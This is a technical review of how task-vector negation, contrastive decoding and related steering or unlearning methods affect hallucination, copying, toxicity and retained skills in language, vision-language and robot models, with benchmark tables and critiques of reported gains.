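Automatic scores measure this trade-off poorly, because they tend to be low for well-supported responses that rephrase heavily and high for unsupported ones that reuse the source's words. Human ratings are better evidence. Three graduate students in language processing rated 218 examples for Daheim and colleagues. They marked a response as attributable only if the passage supported everything in it. They rated cooperativeness, or how well the response took up what the other speaker had said, from 1 to 3. For paraphrasing, they gave 1 for substantial copying and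 2 for real rephrasing. The table shows the ratings for Wizard of Wikipedia.

| System | Attributable | Cooperativeness | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, unsteered | 72.3% | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| Control tokens | 85.5% | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| Control tokens and plain negation | 88.8% | 1.58 | 1.16 |
| Control tokens and EWR | 96.8% | 1.50 | 1.08 |
| Quark | 93.1% | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| EWR and an abstractiveness expert | 75.1% | 1.62 | 1.25 |

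Combining control tokens with EWR raised the share of attributable responses by 24.5 percentage points. The tokens contributed 13.2 points, slightly more than half, and EWR added the other 11.3. The tokens account for a larger share, about two-thirds, of the drop in both cooperativeness and paraphrasing. Much of that is probably because they steer the model toward high overlap with the source.

Even the unsteered model copied most of the time. Its score of 1.19 on the paraphrasing scale means that raters saw real rephrasing about 19% of the time. The most faithful model scored 1.08, or about 8%, so it almost always copied.

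Copying is sometimes appropriate. A customer who asks about a hotel's parking fee may be best served by the exact sentence from the hotel's FAQ. The fall in cooperativeness is more worrying, because a response can be faithful to the passage and still ignore what the other person said. In the anti-expert's training data, personal opinions were labelled as hallucinations, since no passage can support them. Cooperativeness likely fell because subtracting the anti-expert also discourages such remarks, which make a reply sound like part of a conversation.

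Adding plain negation to the control tokens raised attributable responses by 3.3 points. This gain was much smaller than EWR's, but cooperativeness did not fall and rephrasing increased slightly.

BLEU, which compares responses with the human-written originals, fell slightly with EWR, from 18.5 to 18.1. As with ROUGE on XSUM, this is weak evidence of harm. Daheim and colleagues cite earlier research that found hallucinations in over 60% of the responses in three popular dialogue datasets, and a model that stops hallucinating will resemble those responses less.

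### Adding an expert in rephrasing

To counter the copying, Daheim and colleagues trained another expert on responses that rephrase the source passage, using its vocabulary in a different arrangement. They took the third of responses with the shortest copied spans and kept only those in which most of the words also occurred in the passage, because many responses with little overlap would be unfaithful.

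EWR then adds this expert's task vector and subtracts the anti-expert's, each with its own Fisher weights. With the anti-expert's strength held constant, a range of expert strengths made the model both hallucinate less and copy less than the unsteered model, according to the automatic measures.

The human ratings confirm that the abstractiveness expert reduced copying. Paraphrasing rose to 1.25, above the unsteered model's 1.19. But attributable responses rose only from 72.3% to 75.1%, which wasn't statistically significant, and cooperativeness still fell to 1.62. This version didn't use control tokens, so the expert doesn't account for all of the 21.7-point gap between it and the most faithful system. Still, no system in these ratings had both the large gain in faithfulness and the extra rephrasing.

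The result reversed on DSTC9. Attributable responses rose significantly, from 89.7% to 94.7%, but paraphrasing fell from 1.71 to 1.49. The likely cause is how Daheim and colleagues selected the expert's examples. Customer-service replies often end with a follow-up question, such as whether the caller needs anything else. The question copies nothing from the source, so a reply that pastes a source sentence and adds a question can have a low copying score without rephrasing anything.

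### When the experts can't see the source

Steering can also fail in the opposite way, by losing content instead of copying it. Liu and colleagues tried using DExperts to rewrite sentences with a different sentiment. They replaced the base model, GPT-2, with BART, which had learned to reproduce its input, and kept the film-review models as expert and anti-expert.

Given the input "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" and a positive steering strength of 2, the system wrote "A very nice restaurant". The result is fluent and positive, but it omits both the complaint about the staff and the praise for the food. With negative steering, the statement that oat milk is tasty and good for the environment became "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment", which is a new factual claim. In a third example, the system changed the yarn that cats were playing with to "rotten cereal".

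This happens because only BART received the input sentence, while the expert and anti-expert received just the words generated so far. Their ratio for a word such as "rude" reflects how typical the word is of negative reviews, regardless of whether the customer complained about rudeness. At a strength of 2, that ratio can easily outweigh BART's prediction. Once the output begins "A very nice", BART also has to continue from words that don't match the input.

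In Daheim and colleagues' version of DExperts, all three models read the source passage. An anti-expert that sees the source can give a higher probability to an unsupported word than to a supported one, even when the two are equally common. The contrast between the models can then reflect whether the source supports a word, which it couldn't in the rewriting experiment.

Liu and colleagues presented the rewriting as a preliminary exploration, and three examples are too few to show how often content disappears. The risk still matters to anyone who steers summaries for tone. A summary of customer reviews that became more pleasant by omitting the complaints would score well on these papers' measures of toxicity, sentiment and fluency, and only a comparison with the source would reveal the omission.

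### Weight subtraction on newer models

BART and Flan-T5 hallucinated often and had far fewer weights than current models. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested subtraction on four newer models with 1 to 8 billion weights: Llama 3.2 1B, SmolLM2 1.7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They had the models summarise news articles and chat conversations instead of using human-written summaries, then asked GPT-4o to mark any span that the source didn't support. This gave them 111,897 training summaries with the kinds of errors such models really make. Llama 3.2 1B produced unfaithful summaries 64% to 83% of the time, depending on the dataset. Llama 3.1 8B did so 17% to 30% of the time, which left fewer errors to correct.

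They trained one task vector on the faithful summaries and another on the unfaithful ones, then combined them:

θ_new = θ_pre + (1 − ε)τ⁺ − ετ⁻

At ε = 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning on faithful summaries. At ε = 0.5, it is CaPE's rule with λ = 0.5. The two coefficients add up to 1, so subtracting more also gives the expert less weight.

Huang and colleagues compared negation with two training methods that directly lower the probability of the marked tokens. Gradient ascent minimises log p for each marked token, where p is the token's probability. Unlikelihood training minimises −log(1 − p). Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, whereas the unlikelihood loss is close to zero once a token is rare, so further training can barely reduce it.

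All three methods made summaries more faithful than fine-tuning on faithful summaries alone, which is a stronger baseline than the unedited model in the CaPE experiment. Unlikelihood training worked best and was the least sensitive to the choice of ε, followed in faithfulness by negation and then gradient ascent. Subtraction still helps on newer models, but unlikelihood training is a better option for developers who can train on labelled errors.

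A likely reason is that only a small part of an unfaithful summary is hallucinated. In Llama 3.1 8B's unfaithful summaries of XSUM articles, GPT-4o marked only 11.6% of the tokens as hallucinated. Unlikelihood training can target only those tokens, but subtracting a task vector changes the weights used for every token the model writes, even if the training that produced the vector concentrated on the hallucinated ones.

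In one of the paper's examples, Pam tells Robert in a chat that she has to shop, cook and clean for a birthday and has no time to collect some balloons. He agrees to fetch them and asks her to text him the address. The baseline model wrote that Robert would provide the address. The model edited by negation no longer made that mistake, but it wrote that Pam wanted help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning, and that she had given him the address. The model trained with unlikelihood summarised all of this correctly.

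GPT-4o marked the errors in the training data and also produced one of the three faithfulness scores, so that score may favour models that learned GPT-4o's criteria for errors. The other two scores come from separate models. None of the three would show whether the summaries became more faithful by copying more from the source. Daheim and colleagues' raters found that this happened in dialogue.

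## Does contrastive decoding reduce invented facts, or only appear to?

Unlike CaPE and EWR, contrastive decoding tries to reduce invented facts during generation, by subtracting the logits of a version of the model that is more likely to invent them. Benchmark scores often improve, but for models that describe images, two studies from 2025 and 2026 found that the improvement has little to do with inventing fewer objects.

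### A model trained to fabricate

*Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) introduced induce-then-contrast decoding for text. The anti-expert is a copy of the base model made to invent facts. According to *DHI* (2026), a successor to the method, developers usually make this copy by fine-tuning on non-factual text, though a suitable prompt can also work. *HICD* (2025), another variant, contrasts the two models using the DExperts rule with an anti-expert but no expert.

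Suppose the base model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Canberra a probability of 0.5, Sydney 0.4 and Melbourne 0.1. If the fabricating model gives them 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, then at α = 1 Canberra's probability rises to 0.90 and Sydney's falls to 0.08. But if the fabricating model gives most of its probability to a different wrong answer, with Canberra at 0.1, Sydney at 0.1 and Melbourne at 0.8, Sydney's probability only falls to 0.39. The contrast mainly suppresses Melbourne, which the base model was already unlikely to choose.

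The fabricating model therefore has to make the same mistakes as the base model, which is hard to achieve with a fixed collection of false statements. *DHI* induces fabrication from factual data by changing the training loss, so it needs no false examples. *HICD* induces it by dispersing the model's attention over the text.

Zhang and colleagues reported better scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and on FActScore, which checks the individual claims in generated biographies. On TruthfulQA, the method brought Llama 2 7B Chat roughly level with ChatGPT, and Mistral 7B Instruct roughly level with GPT-4. All four models are now well out of date, but these were large gains for such small models at the time.

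### Weakening the picture instead of the model

An image-describing model can serve as its own anti-expert if it is also given a worse view of the image. With less visual information, it should rely more on which objects usually appear together, such as chairs around a table, and so mention objects that aren't there. Subtracting the logits it produces with the worse view should then remove those guesses. Li and colleagues proposed a similar method for text in 2022, weakening the amateur by showing it only part of the prompt.

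Three methods do this in different ways. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding puts a misleading instruction before the question and leaves the image unchanged. Self-introspective decoding (SID) discards most of the image inside the network, keeping only the parts that received the least attention in the early layers. All three also truncate, usually with Li and colleagues' cut-off of 0.1.

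Their best-known results come from POPE, a test with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the image and half are about absent objects. Answering "yes" to a question about an absent object counts as a hallucination.

### More "yes" answers

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, counted the "yes" answers as well as the correct ones. They tested LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open image-describing model, which always chose the more likely answer. Because the questions are split evenly between present and absent objects, the percentage of absent objects to which the model said "yes" equals its overall percentage of "yes" answers, minus its percentage accuracy, plus 50. The last column of the table gives this rate.

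| Questions | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | No contrast | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2% |
| COCO, random objects | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 8% |
| COCO, random objects | SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 4% |
| GQA, misleading objects | No contrast | 80.9% | 54.0% | 23% |
| GQA, misleading objects | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 35% |
| GQA, misleading objects | SID | 79.9% | 57.8% | 28% |

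On the COCO photographs, VCD improved accuracy but nearly quadrupled the rate of hallucinated objects. The unsteered model answered "no" too often on these photographs, so more of VCD's extra "yes" answers identified missed objects than invented absent ones. On the GQA questions, where the model already answered "yes" too often, the same shift toward "yes" lowered accuracy.

The shift occurs because the noisy image doesn't do what VCD needs. When LLaVA saw only the noisy COCO images, it answered "yes" just 28.2% of the time and was right 76.7% of the time. By the same calculation, it accepted only 1.5% of the absent objects, fewer than with clear images. The supposedly hallucinating version mostly failed to see things, and subtracting its preference for "no" produced more "yes" answers. (Yin and colleagues' figures for SID's weakened input on COCO can't be right, since a model that says "yes"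 23.6% of the time can't score 79.0% on evenly split questions.)

Yin and colleagues then tried two ways of getting more "yes" answers without trying to detect hallucinations. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. Across three models and three sets of COCO questions, changing close answers beat VCD in all nine comparisons, and the added prompt beat SID in eight. On the random COCO questions, LLaVA reached 89.6% when close answers were changed and 88.6% with VCD.

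### Truncation by itself

A second problem is that many reports of improvement compare contrastive decoding with plain sampling. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA assigns "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% when asked about a phone that isn't in the picture. Plain sampling therefore gets this wrong about one time in eleven. With a cut-off of 0.1, a candidate needs at least a tenth of the top probability, here 9.12%, so truncation alone removes "yes" and makes the model always answer correctly, with no contribution from the contrast.

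To separate the two effects, Yin and colleagues sampled with truncation but no contrast. On GQA, accuracy rose by an average of 1.4 points over plain sampling, compared with 2.0 points for VCD. By these figures, truncation accounts for about 70% of the benefit, though Yin and colleagues conclude that it accounts for nearly all. VCD beat truncation alone in all nine comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Part of that lead may come from the sharpening that occurs without a separate expert.

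The benefit of contrastive decoding depends on starting from a poor baseline. On the misleading GQA questions, LLaVA scored 75.1% with plain sampling, 76.3% with truncation and 76.4% with VCD. Always choosing the likelier answer gave 80.9% without extra computation.

Free descriptions are a fairer test because a general preference for "yes" can't improve the results. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* tested three models on 500 photographs. The table gives the share of descriptions that mention at least one absent object. Where truncation applies, the cut-off is 0.1.

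| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Truncation alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Always the likeliest token | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

VCD did worse than truncation alone on all three models, so adding the contrast seems to have undone some of truncation's benefit. SID beat truncation on LLaVA but not on the two newer models. Always taking the most likely token gave the fewest hallucinations in every case. The measure covers only 80 kinds of object, so it misses anything else a model invents, but this applies to every method.

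### Is the contrast related to the errors at all?

The same 2026 paper examines LLaVA's internals for an explanation. If VCD worked as intended, it would push the model away from "yes" more strongly when the object is absent. The researchers ranked the questions that LLaVA answered with "yes" by the size of that push. A randomly chosen hallucination ranked above a randomly chosen correct answer 52.3% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes".

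LLaVA's internal activations contained the information needed to do better. A simple classifier could detect from the eighth layer onwards whether the object was present. But much of this information also remains in the weakened run, especially when only the instruction changes, so the subtraction largely cancels it.

Adding the same number to the "yes" score for every question raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of the three contrastive methods did. The researchers chose the number using the same questions, which gives it some advantage. Still, the number contains no information about any image, so a method can improve accuracy this much without detecting any hallucinations.

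Instruction contrast and SID ranked hallucinations somewhat better than chance, at 63.9% and 69.1%. SID's ranking isn't much use on yes-or-no questions, because SID pushed both groups towards "yes", though it pushed the hallucinations less.

The evidence from free descriptions is less clear-cut. The paper counts how often each method raised the logits of the object words the model wrote. With VCD on LLaVA, the logits rose for 66.5% of words for invented objects and 61.1% of words for real ones. On Qwen2.5-VL, VCD lowered the logits of most words for real objects. However, a higher logit doesn't make a word more likely if the logits of its competitors rise further, and the model was more likely to write words that the contrast had raised, so they were more likely to be counted. The average changes are more informative. SID raised the logits of real objects more than those of invented ones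 on all three models, by 0.85 against 0.27 on LLaVA. The paper's conclusion that the contrast contains no signal about hallucination therefore seems too strong for SID.

In another control, the researchers replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size and kept the truncation. With LLaVA, 51.4% of descriptions then mentioned an absent object, compared with 57.2% for VCD. Random numbers contain no information about which objects are present, so they probably did little, and the result mainly confirms the effect of truncation.

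The developers of the three methods don't appear to have published a reply, and new versions keep coming out. *Mask What Matters* (2026) targets the distortion at objects in the image instead of adding noise everywhere. In principle, this could reduce the cancellation. Hiding a chair that is in the image should change the weakened run's answer, whereas hiding parts of an image without a chair should make less difference. Testing this would require the same controls.

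It isn't clear how far the criticism applies to text. Zhang and colleagues trained their anti-expert to fabricate, so it may reproduce real errors more closely than a model given a noisy image. And when a test only compares the probabilities of ready-made answers, nothing is sampled, so truncation can't help by making sampling less random. But a one-sided shift could still occur. Many true answers on TruthfulQA reject the question's premise, and a model trained to assert falsehoods would rarely produce phrases like "there is no evidence that". Subtracting it would favour such phrases whether or not the evidence exists. A simple check would be to give cautious answers a constant bonus instead and compare the results.

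### When the right answer is the obvious one

Subtracting a weak model's logits also penalises the answers that it gets right, as in the earlier example where "Invertebrates" overtook "Bees".

Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness" and tested it by making questions easier. They used QASC, a set of school science questions that comes with the facts needed to answer them. Pythia 6.9B was the base model and Pythia 70M, about a hundredth of its size, was the amateur. The amateur should often fail without the facts, so subtracting its predictions should be safe. Adding the facts to the prompt should help the amateur find the right answer more often, and the contrast should then penalise that answer.

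The table shows perplexity on the correct answer, so lower is better.

| Method | Question only | Question and facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, no contrast | 8.127 | 5.702 |
| Contrastive decoding | 7.741 | 5.693 |
| Chang and colleagues' corrected method | 7.766 | 5.020 |
| Pythia 12B, no contrast | 7.612 | 4.783 |

Contrastive decoding closed about 75% of the gap between the 6.9B and 12B models without the facts, but only about 1% with them. The corrected method did equally well without the facts and much better with them. It uses models of intermediate size to estimate where each token's probability would level off as models grow, then fine-tunes the amateur so that subtracting its logits gives roughly that probability. An answer that is likely under models of every size should therefore stay likely.

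This evidence is indirect, because Chang and colleagues didn't count how often the contrast demoted a correct answer. Accuracy with the facts rose slightly, from 85.6% to 86.2%, so the contrast can't have spoiled many more answers than it fixed. The penalty may be larger in practice, though, since they chose the best contrast strength for each task. CommonsenseQA, which they count among the easier tests, is an exception to the pattern. Contrastive decoding cut perplexity there from 8.380 to 6.176, well below the 12B model's 8.140.

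### Adding scores only when two models disagree

*SFAD* (Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026) avoids the penalty by adding scores instead of subtracting them. Its method, speculative factuality-aware decoding, is for cases where a document in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Context-aware decoding, the contrastive approach to this problem, subtracts the logits computed without the document from those computed with it. This requires running the model twice, which roughly doubles the time.

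SFAD uses a small draft model, Qwen3-1.7B, to steer Qwen3-14B. Chen and colleagues trained the draft model on about 36,000 examples to prefer answers that follow the document over answers that contradict it. They made some of the bad answers by swapping a name, changing a number or reversing a relationship. In one, a footballer's degree comes from Vitesse Arnhem, a football club, instead of Keio University.

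At each token, the program takes these steps:

1. It measures how certain the draft is, using the same entropy formula as CoGATE but squaring the result.
2. It measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. Multiplying this by the draft's certainty gives a score that Chen and colleagues call epistemic friction.
3. If the friction is below 0.5, it uses ordinary speculative decoding, in which the large model accepts or rejects the draft's token.
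4. If the friction is 0.5 or more, it adds part of the difference in logits to every plausible token that the draft scores higher than the large model does. It never subtracts anything.

In one example, the divergence was between 0.52 and 0.58 where the models differed only in wording. The draft's certainty was about 0.3 at those points, so the friction stayed below 0.2 and the program changed nothing. At a real conflict, a divergence of 0.89 and a certainty of 0.97 gave a friction of 0.86. When both models favour the same obvious answer, the divergence is small and the program does not change that answer.

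Adding 5 to all of the draft's logits wouldn't change its probabilities, but it would change which tokens the rule in step 4 boosts and by how much. Comparing log probabilities would avoid this problem.

Chen and colleagues tested conflicts on 200 examples. SFAD scored 85.2 for faithfulness to the document, compared with 38.5 for standard speculative decoding and about 63.5 for the best contrastive method. They attribute the low score of standard speculative decoding to its untrained draft model, but the technique is designed to preserve the distribution of the large model, Qwen3-14B, so 38.5 should be close to that model's own score. On MQuAKE, another collection of conflicts, tokens that agree with the document had an average probability of 18.73% in the large model, 18.91% with standard speculative decoding and 62.45% with SFAD.

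The 200 examples come from a collection that also supplied 12,000 of the draft's training examples, so other kinds of conflict may be harder. Faithfulness also depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.5, the program steered 22.4% of tokens and faithfulness was 85.2. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cut these figures to 12.1% and 62.4. Lowering it to 0.1 steered nearly half of all tokens but raised faithfulness only to 86.7.

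On ordinary question answering with documents, the measure was the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly.

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | PopQA | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unsteered | 53.87% | 41.77% | 78.21% | 1.00 |
| Context-aware decoding | 41.43% | 39.51% | 71.29% | 2.00 |
| AdaCAD, its adaptive version | 82.11% | 45.63% | 77.39% | 2.15 |
| SFAD | 85.12% | 52.19% | 86.39% | 0.82 |

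Context-aware decoding made all three scores worse, while AdaCAD, which adapts the contrast to the degree of conflict, raised the TriviaQA score by 28 points. Subtraction can evidently work well if its strength depends on the degree of conflict. Much of SFAD's advantage over context-aware decoding may therefore come from intervening selectively, not from adding instead of subtracting.

Chen and colleagues also compared adding with subtracting inside SFAD, and adding scored higher on PopQA, at 86.39% against 83.12%. That comparison is hard to trust because its word-overlap scores for SFAD on PopQA and HotpotQA are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for two different datasets, XSum and CLAPNQ.

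SFAD barely changed accuracy on school mathematics, from 91.35% to 91.27%. However, it aims to make a model more faithful to the document it is given, and a more faithful model will also repeat the document's mistakes, even when it would have answered correctly from memory.

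## Is the unwanted behaviour removed or only suppressed, and what else changes with it?

A report that steering made a model less toxic can imply up to three things: the behaviour appears less often, the model has lost the underlying ability, and nothing else has changed. Counting bad outputs on fresh prompts can show only that the behaviour is rarer. To show that the ability is gone, researchers have to try to bring it back through indirect questions, repeated sampling or further training, and compare the result with a model that never had it. To show that nothing else has changed, they need to test the model on control tasks, including some close to the unwanted behaviour, and consider the worst result as well as the average.

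Decoding-time steering leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so the model can still produce the unwanted behaviour. We can therefore claim only that the behaviour appears less often.

Task-vector negation changes the weights, so it could in principle remove an ability. The most direct tests of this on language models come from machine unlearning, which is research on making a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data. For example, a developer might use unlearning after an author asks for a book to be removed.

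### Forgetting news and novels

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on text it would later have to forget and text it should keep. They fine-tuned a second copy only on the text to keep, to show what perfect forgetting would look like. In the News test, both sets were BBC articles. In the Books test, the model had to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it had learned from a fan wiki about them.

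The benchmark has six criteria. The model should no longer recite the text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was in the training data. It should also keep its other knowledge and cope with large deletions and repeated deletion requests. The table covers recitation, questions about the forgotten text and questions about the text to keep. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with the correct wording or answer.

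| Model | News: recites | News: answers | News: keeps | Books: recites | Books: answers | Books: keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Never trained on the text | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Task-vector negation | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Decoding-time contrast | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
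| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Negation preserved the model's other knowledge because it changed almost nothing. The paper's results contradict its introduction's claims that task vectors are especially effective at removing memorised text and that they sharply reduce the model's usefulness.

The likely reason is that the model had already learned the text too well. Lee and colleagues made the task vector by training the model on the same text for ten more passes. A model that can already recite Harry Potter almost perfectly has little left to learn from it, so its weights probably moved very little. This fits Ilharco and colleagues' warning that negation is a poor choice for behaviour a model already shows strongly. Lee and colleagues also subtracted the vector at λ = 1, and a larger value might have removed more.

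The decoding-time method in the table uses an overtrained copy of the model as an anti-expert and subtracts its probabilities. On Books, this brought recitation close to the level of the model that had never been trained on the novels, but the steered model still answered questions about them nearly as well as before. Testing only for recitation would have missed this remaining knowledge.

Unlearning shouldn't reduce the score to zero either, because the model that never read the novels still scored 28.9 on questions about them. A model that gets nothing right has lost more than the novels, and gradient ascent did also destroy knowledge that was meant to be kept. A common test for whether a text was in the training data checks how well the model predicts it. Unusually good predictions can suggest that the model was trained on the text, and unusually bad ones can suggest that the text was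 deleted. Negation left the result of this test unchanged on both News and Books.

Lee and colleagues' results for repeated requests cover only gradient methods. According to *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), subtracting a task vector once is less likely than gradient ascent to remove too much, but the damage builds up over successive requests. Damage built up in a similar way when Perin and colleagues negated three traits at once.

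### Getting the answers back

Negation removed more in a later benchmark. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on three newer models, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. They asked about each fact directly and through questions that need an extra step of reasoning. For example, a model that has forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France shouldn't be able to name the continent where he held citizenship.

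They then tried to recover the forgotten answers without giving the models any new information. They sampled answers instead of always taking the most likely one, repeated the important words of the question, or quantised the model (rounded its weights to save memory). The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model lost, and the share of answers forgotten on direct questions that came back.

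| Model | Accuracy lost, direct questions | Accuracy lost, elimination questions | Recovered by sampling | Recovered by repeating key words | Recovered by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0% | 34.9% | 32.6% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.9% | 25.8% | 15.9% | 16.9% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.0% | 31.6% | 32.5% | 29.9% | 56.8% |

Elimination questions, which the model answers by ruling out the alternatives, were much harder to suppress than direct ones. Questions that chain two facts together lost slightly more accuracy than direct questions (63.5% to 76.8%), perhaps because the chain fails if either fact is missing. Many earlier benchmarks used only direct and chained questions, so they would have made negation look more thorough than it was.

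The return of unwanted behaviour after rounding is the most awkward result for developers, because they often round weights anyway to make a model cheaper to run. Suppose a weight is 0.50 and negation changes it to 0.53. If the program stores weights to the nearest 0.1, both become 0.5 and the edit disappears. A small λ protects the model's other abilities, but it also makes more of the changes small enough for rounding to erase.

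Qian and colleagues don't compare these percentages with a baseline from a model that never learned the facts. Such a model would also get some questions right by guessing, especially when it samples, so part of the apparent recovery may be luck.

This problem is worse in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025). They recovered answers by adding a reminder of the question's key words to the prompt, with the model always choosing its most likely answer. After negation, they recovered 83.3% of the forgotten News answers, 50.0% of the Books answers and 65.2% of the answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. But they tried several combinations of key words for each question, and several attempts at a multiple-choice question will often succeed by chance. The News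 and Books figures may also rest on very few questions, since they match five out of six and three out of six, and MUSE suggests that negation makes a model forget little of this material.

The same study suggests how an answer can be missing yet easy to recover. The negated model relied on roughly the same words in the question as before in 72.0% of cases where it still answered a News question correctly, but in only 27.3% of cases where it had forgotten the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning mainly breaks the link between the question's key words and the answer. The figures fit that explanation, but a model that gives a different answer would probably rely on different words whatever the cause.

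### Subtracting only what several models agree on

Kim, Han and Choe (2024), in *NegMerge*, try to make negation more selective. Developers usually fine-tune many models with different training settings, keep the one whose task vector works best and discard the rest. NegMerge uses them all:

1. Fine-tune between 10 and 30 models on the data to forget, with different settings, and compute a task vector for each.
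2. For each weight, check whether all the vectors have the same sign.
3. If they do, average the changes. If they don't, set the change for that weight to zero.
4. Subtract the merged vector, scaled by λ, from the original model.

Suppose three models change one weight by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. All three changes are positive, so the merged vector contains their average, 0.2. If the changes to another weight are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, their signs differ, so the merged vector contains zero and that weight stays as it was.

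The idea is that changes caused by the data should appear under all settings, while changes caused by the settings should vary. If the signs were random, a weight's change would have the same sign in all 30 models about twice in a billion times, so agreement is very unlikely to be accidental. Agreement can still reflect something more general than the data to forget, because all the models share a starting point and a training objective. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, says only that the agreed changes are "presumed" to reflect the knowledge to forget.

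Kim and colleagues tested the method on the CLIP image classifiers from the original negation experiments, again requiring each model to keep about 95% of its ImageNet accuracy. On the smallest model, average accuracy on the eight datasets to be forgotten fell from 48.1% to 23.6% after subtracting the best single vector, and to 20.8% with NegMerge. On the largest, it fell from 65.2% to 19.2% and 17.3%, respectively. Averaging all the vectors without the sign test gave 22.5% on the smallest model and 18.1% on the largest, so averaging alone accounts for part of the gain.

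The merged vector changed only 5–10% of the weights, though even an ordinary task vector left nearly half of them unchanged. Kim and colleagues also tried subtracting only the changes on which the vectors disagreed, using a dataset of car models. Accuracy fell from 59.6% to 40.2%, compared with 27.4% when they subtracted only the agreed changes. The agreed changes had the larger effect, but the model's ability to recognise cars also depends considerably on the others.

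A separate experiment tried to make a small image classifier forget a random tenth of its training pictures, and compared the results with a classifier retrained without them. The retrained classifier still recognised 94.8% of those pictures, since it had learned from similar ones, and the NegMerge model recognised 96.6%. Averaged over four measures, NegMerge differed from the retrained classifier by 1.07 percentage points, and ordinary negation by 1.62. On two harder image collections, the two methods were almost level, but both differed from the retrained classifier much more, by over 7 points on one collection and over 17 on the other.

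NegMerge mainly addresses side effects. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether further training would bring the forgotten skills back. They tested only image models, though they expect the method to work on language models too.

### Ten robot skills

The most detailed test of side effects comes from robotics. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) studies models that control a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. The researchers started with a model trained on ten household skills, such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on the stove. For each skill, they subtracted the task vector of a model trained on that skill alone, then tested all ten skills with 20 attempts each.

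| Outcome at λ = 1 | Number of skills | Success on the targeted skill | Share of baseline success kept by the other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, others partly kept | 5 | 0–15% | 44–65% |
| Resisted | 3 | 30–100% | 10–44% |
| Suppressed, all others lost | 2 | 0% | 0% |

An edit could damage other skills even when it failed to remove the one it targeted. Subtracting the vector for turning on the stove left that skill at 100% but cut the others to 37% of their baseline on average.

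For each of the five skills in the top row, the researchers chose the smallest λ that brought the target skill to 0%, then tested the edited models from new starting positions. All five target skills stayed at 0%, but the other skills fell to an average of 52% of their baseline.

| Skill removed | λ | Share of baseline kept by the other skills | Success on the worst-affected other skill |
|---|---|---|---|
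| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 78% | 35% |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 1 | 65% | 0% |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 1 | 48% | 0% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 1 | 65% | 0% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | 4% | 0% |

The cream cheese row shows that suppressing the last of an unwanted skill can severely damage the others. At λ = 1, the cream cheese skill still succeeded 15% of the time, and the other skills kept 64% of their baseline performance. Raising λ to 1.25 eliminated the remaining 15%, along with nearly all of the other skills' performance.

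Two other methods did less damage to the remaining nine skills. A model retrained on those nine, without the middle drawer, succeeded at them 95.6% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the negated model. A gradient method that also trained on examples of the skills to keep reached 88.3%. Both methods need data and training at the time of removal, whereas subtracting the task vector takes less than a second once the vector exists.

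Subtracting several vectors at once failed almost completely. With two vectors, each scaled down to compensate, the robot succeeded at the other skills only 10% of the time. With three or more, it could do nothing. Removing the components that the vectors shared with each other or with a skill the researchers wanted to keep didn't help. At full strength, performance on every skill still collapsed, and at half strength, the targeted skills still worked 15–40% of the time.

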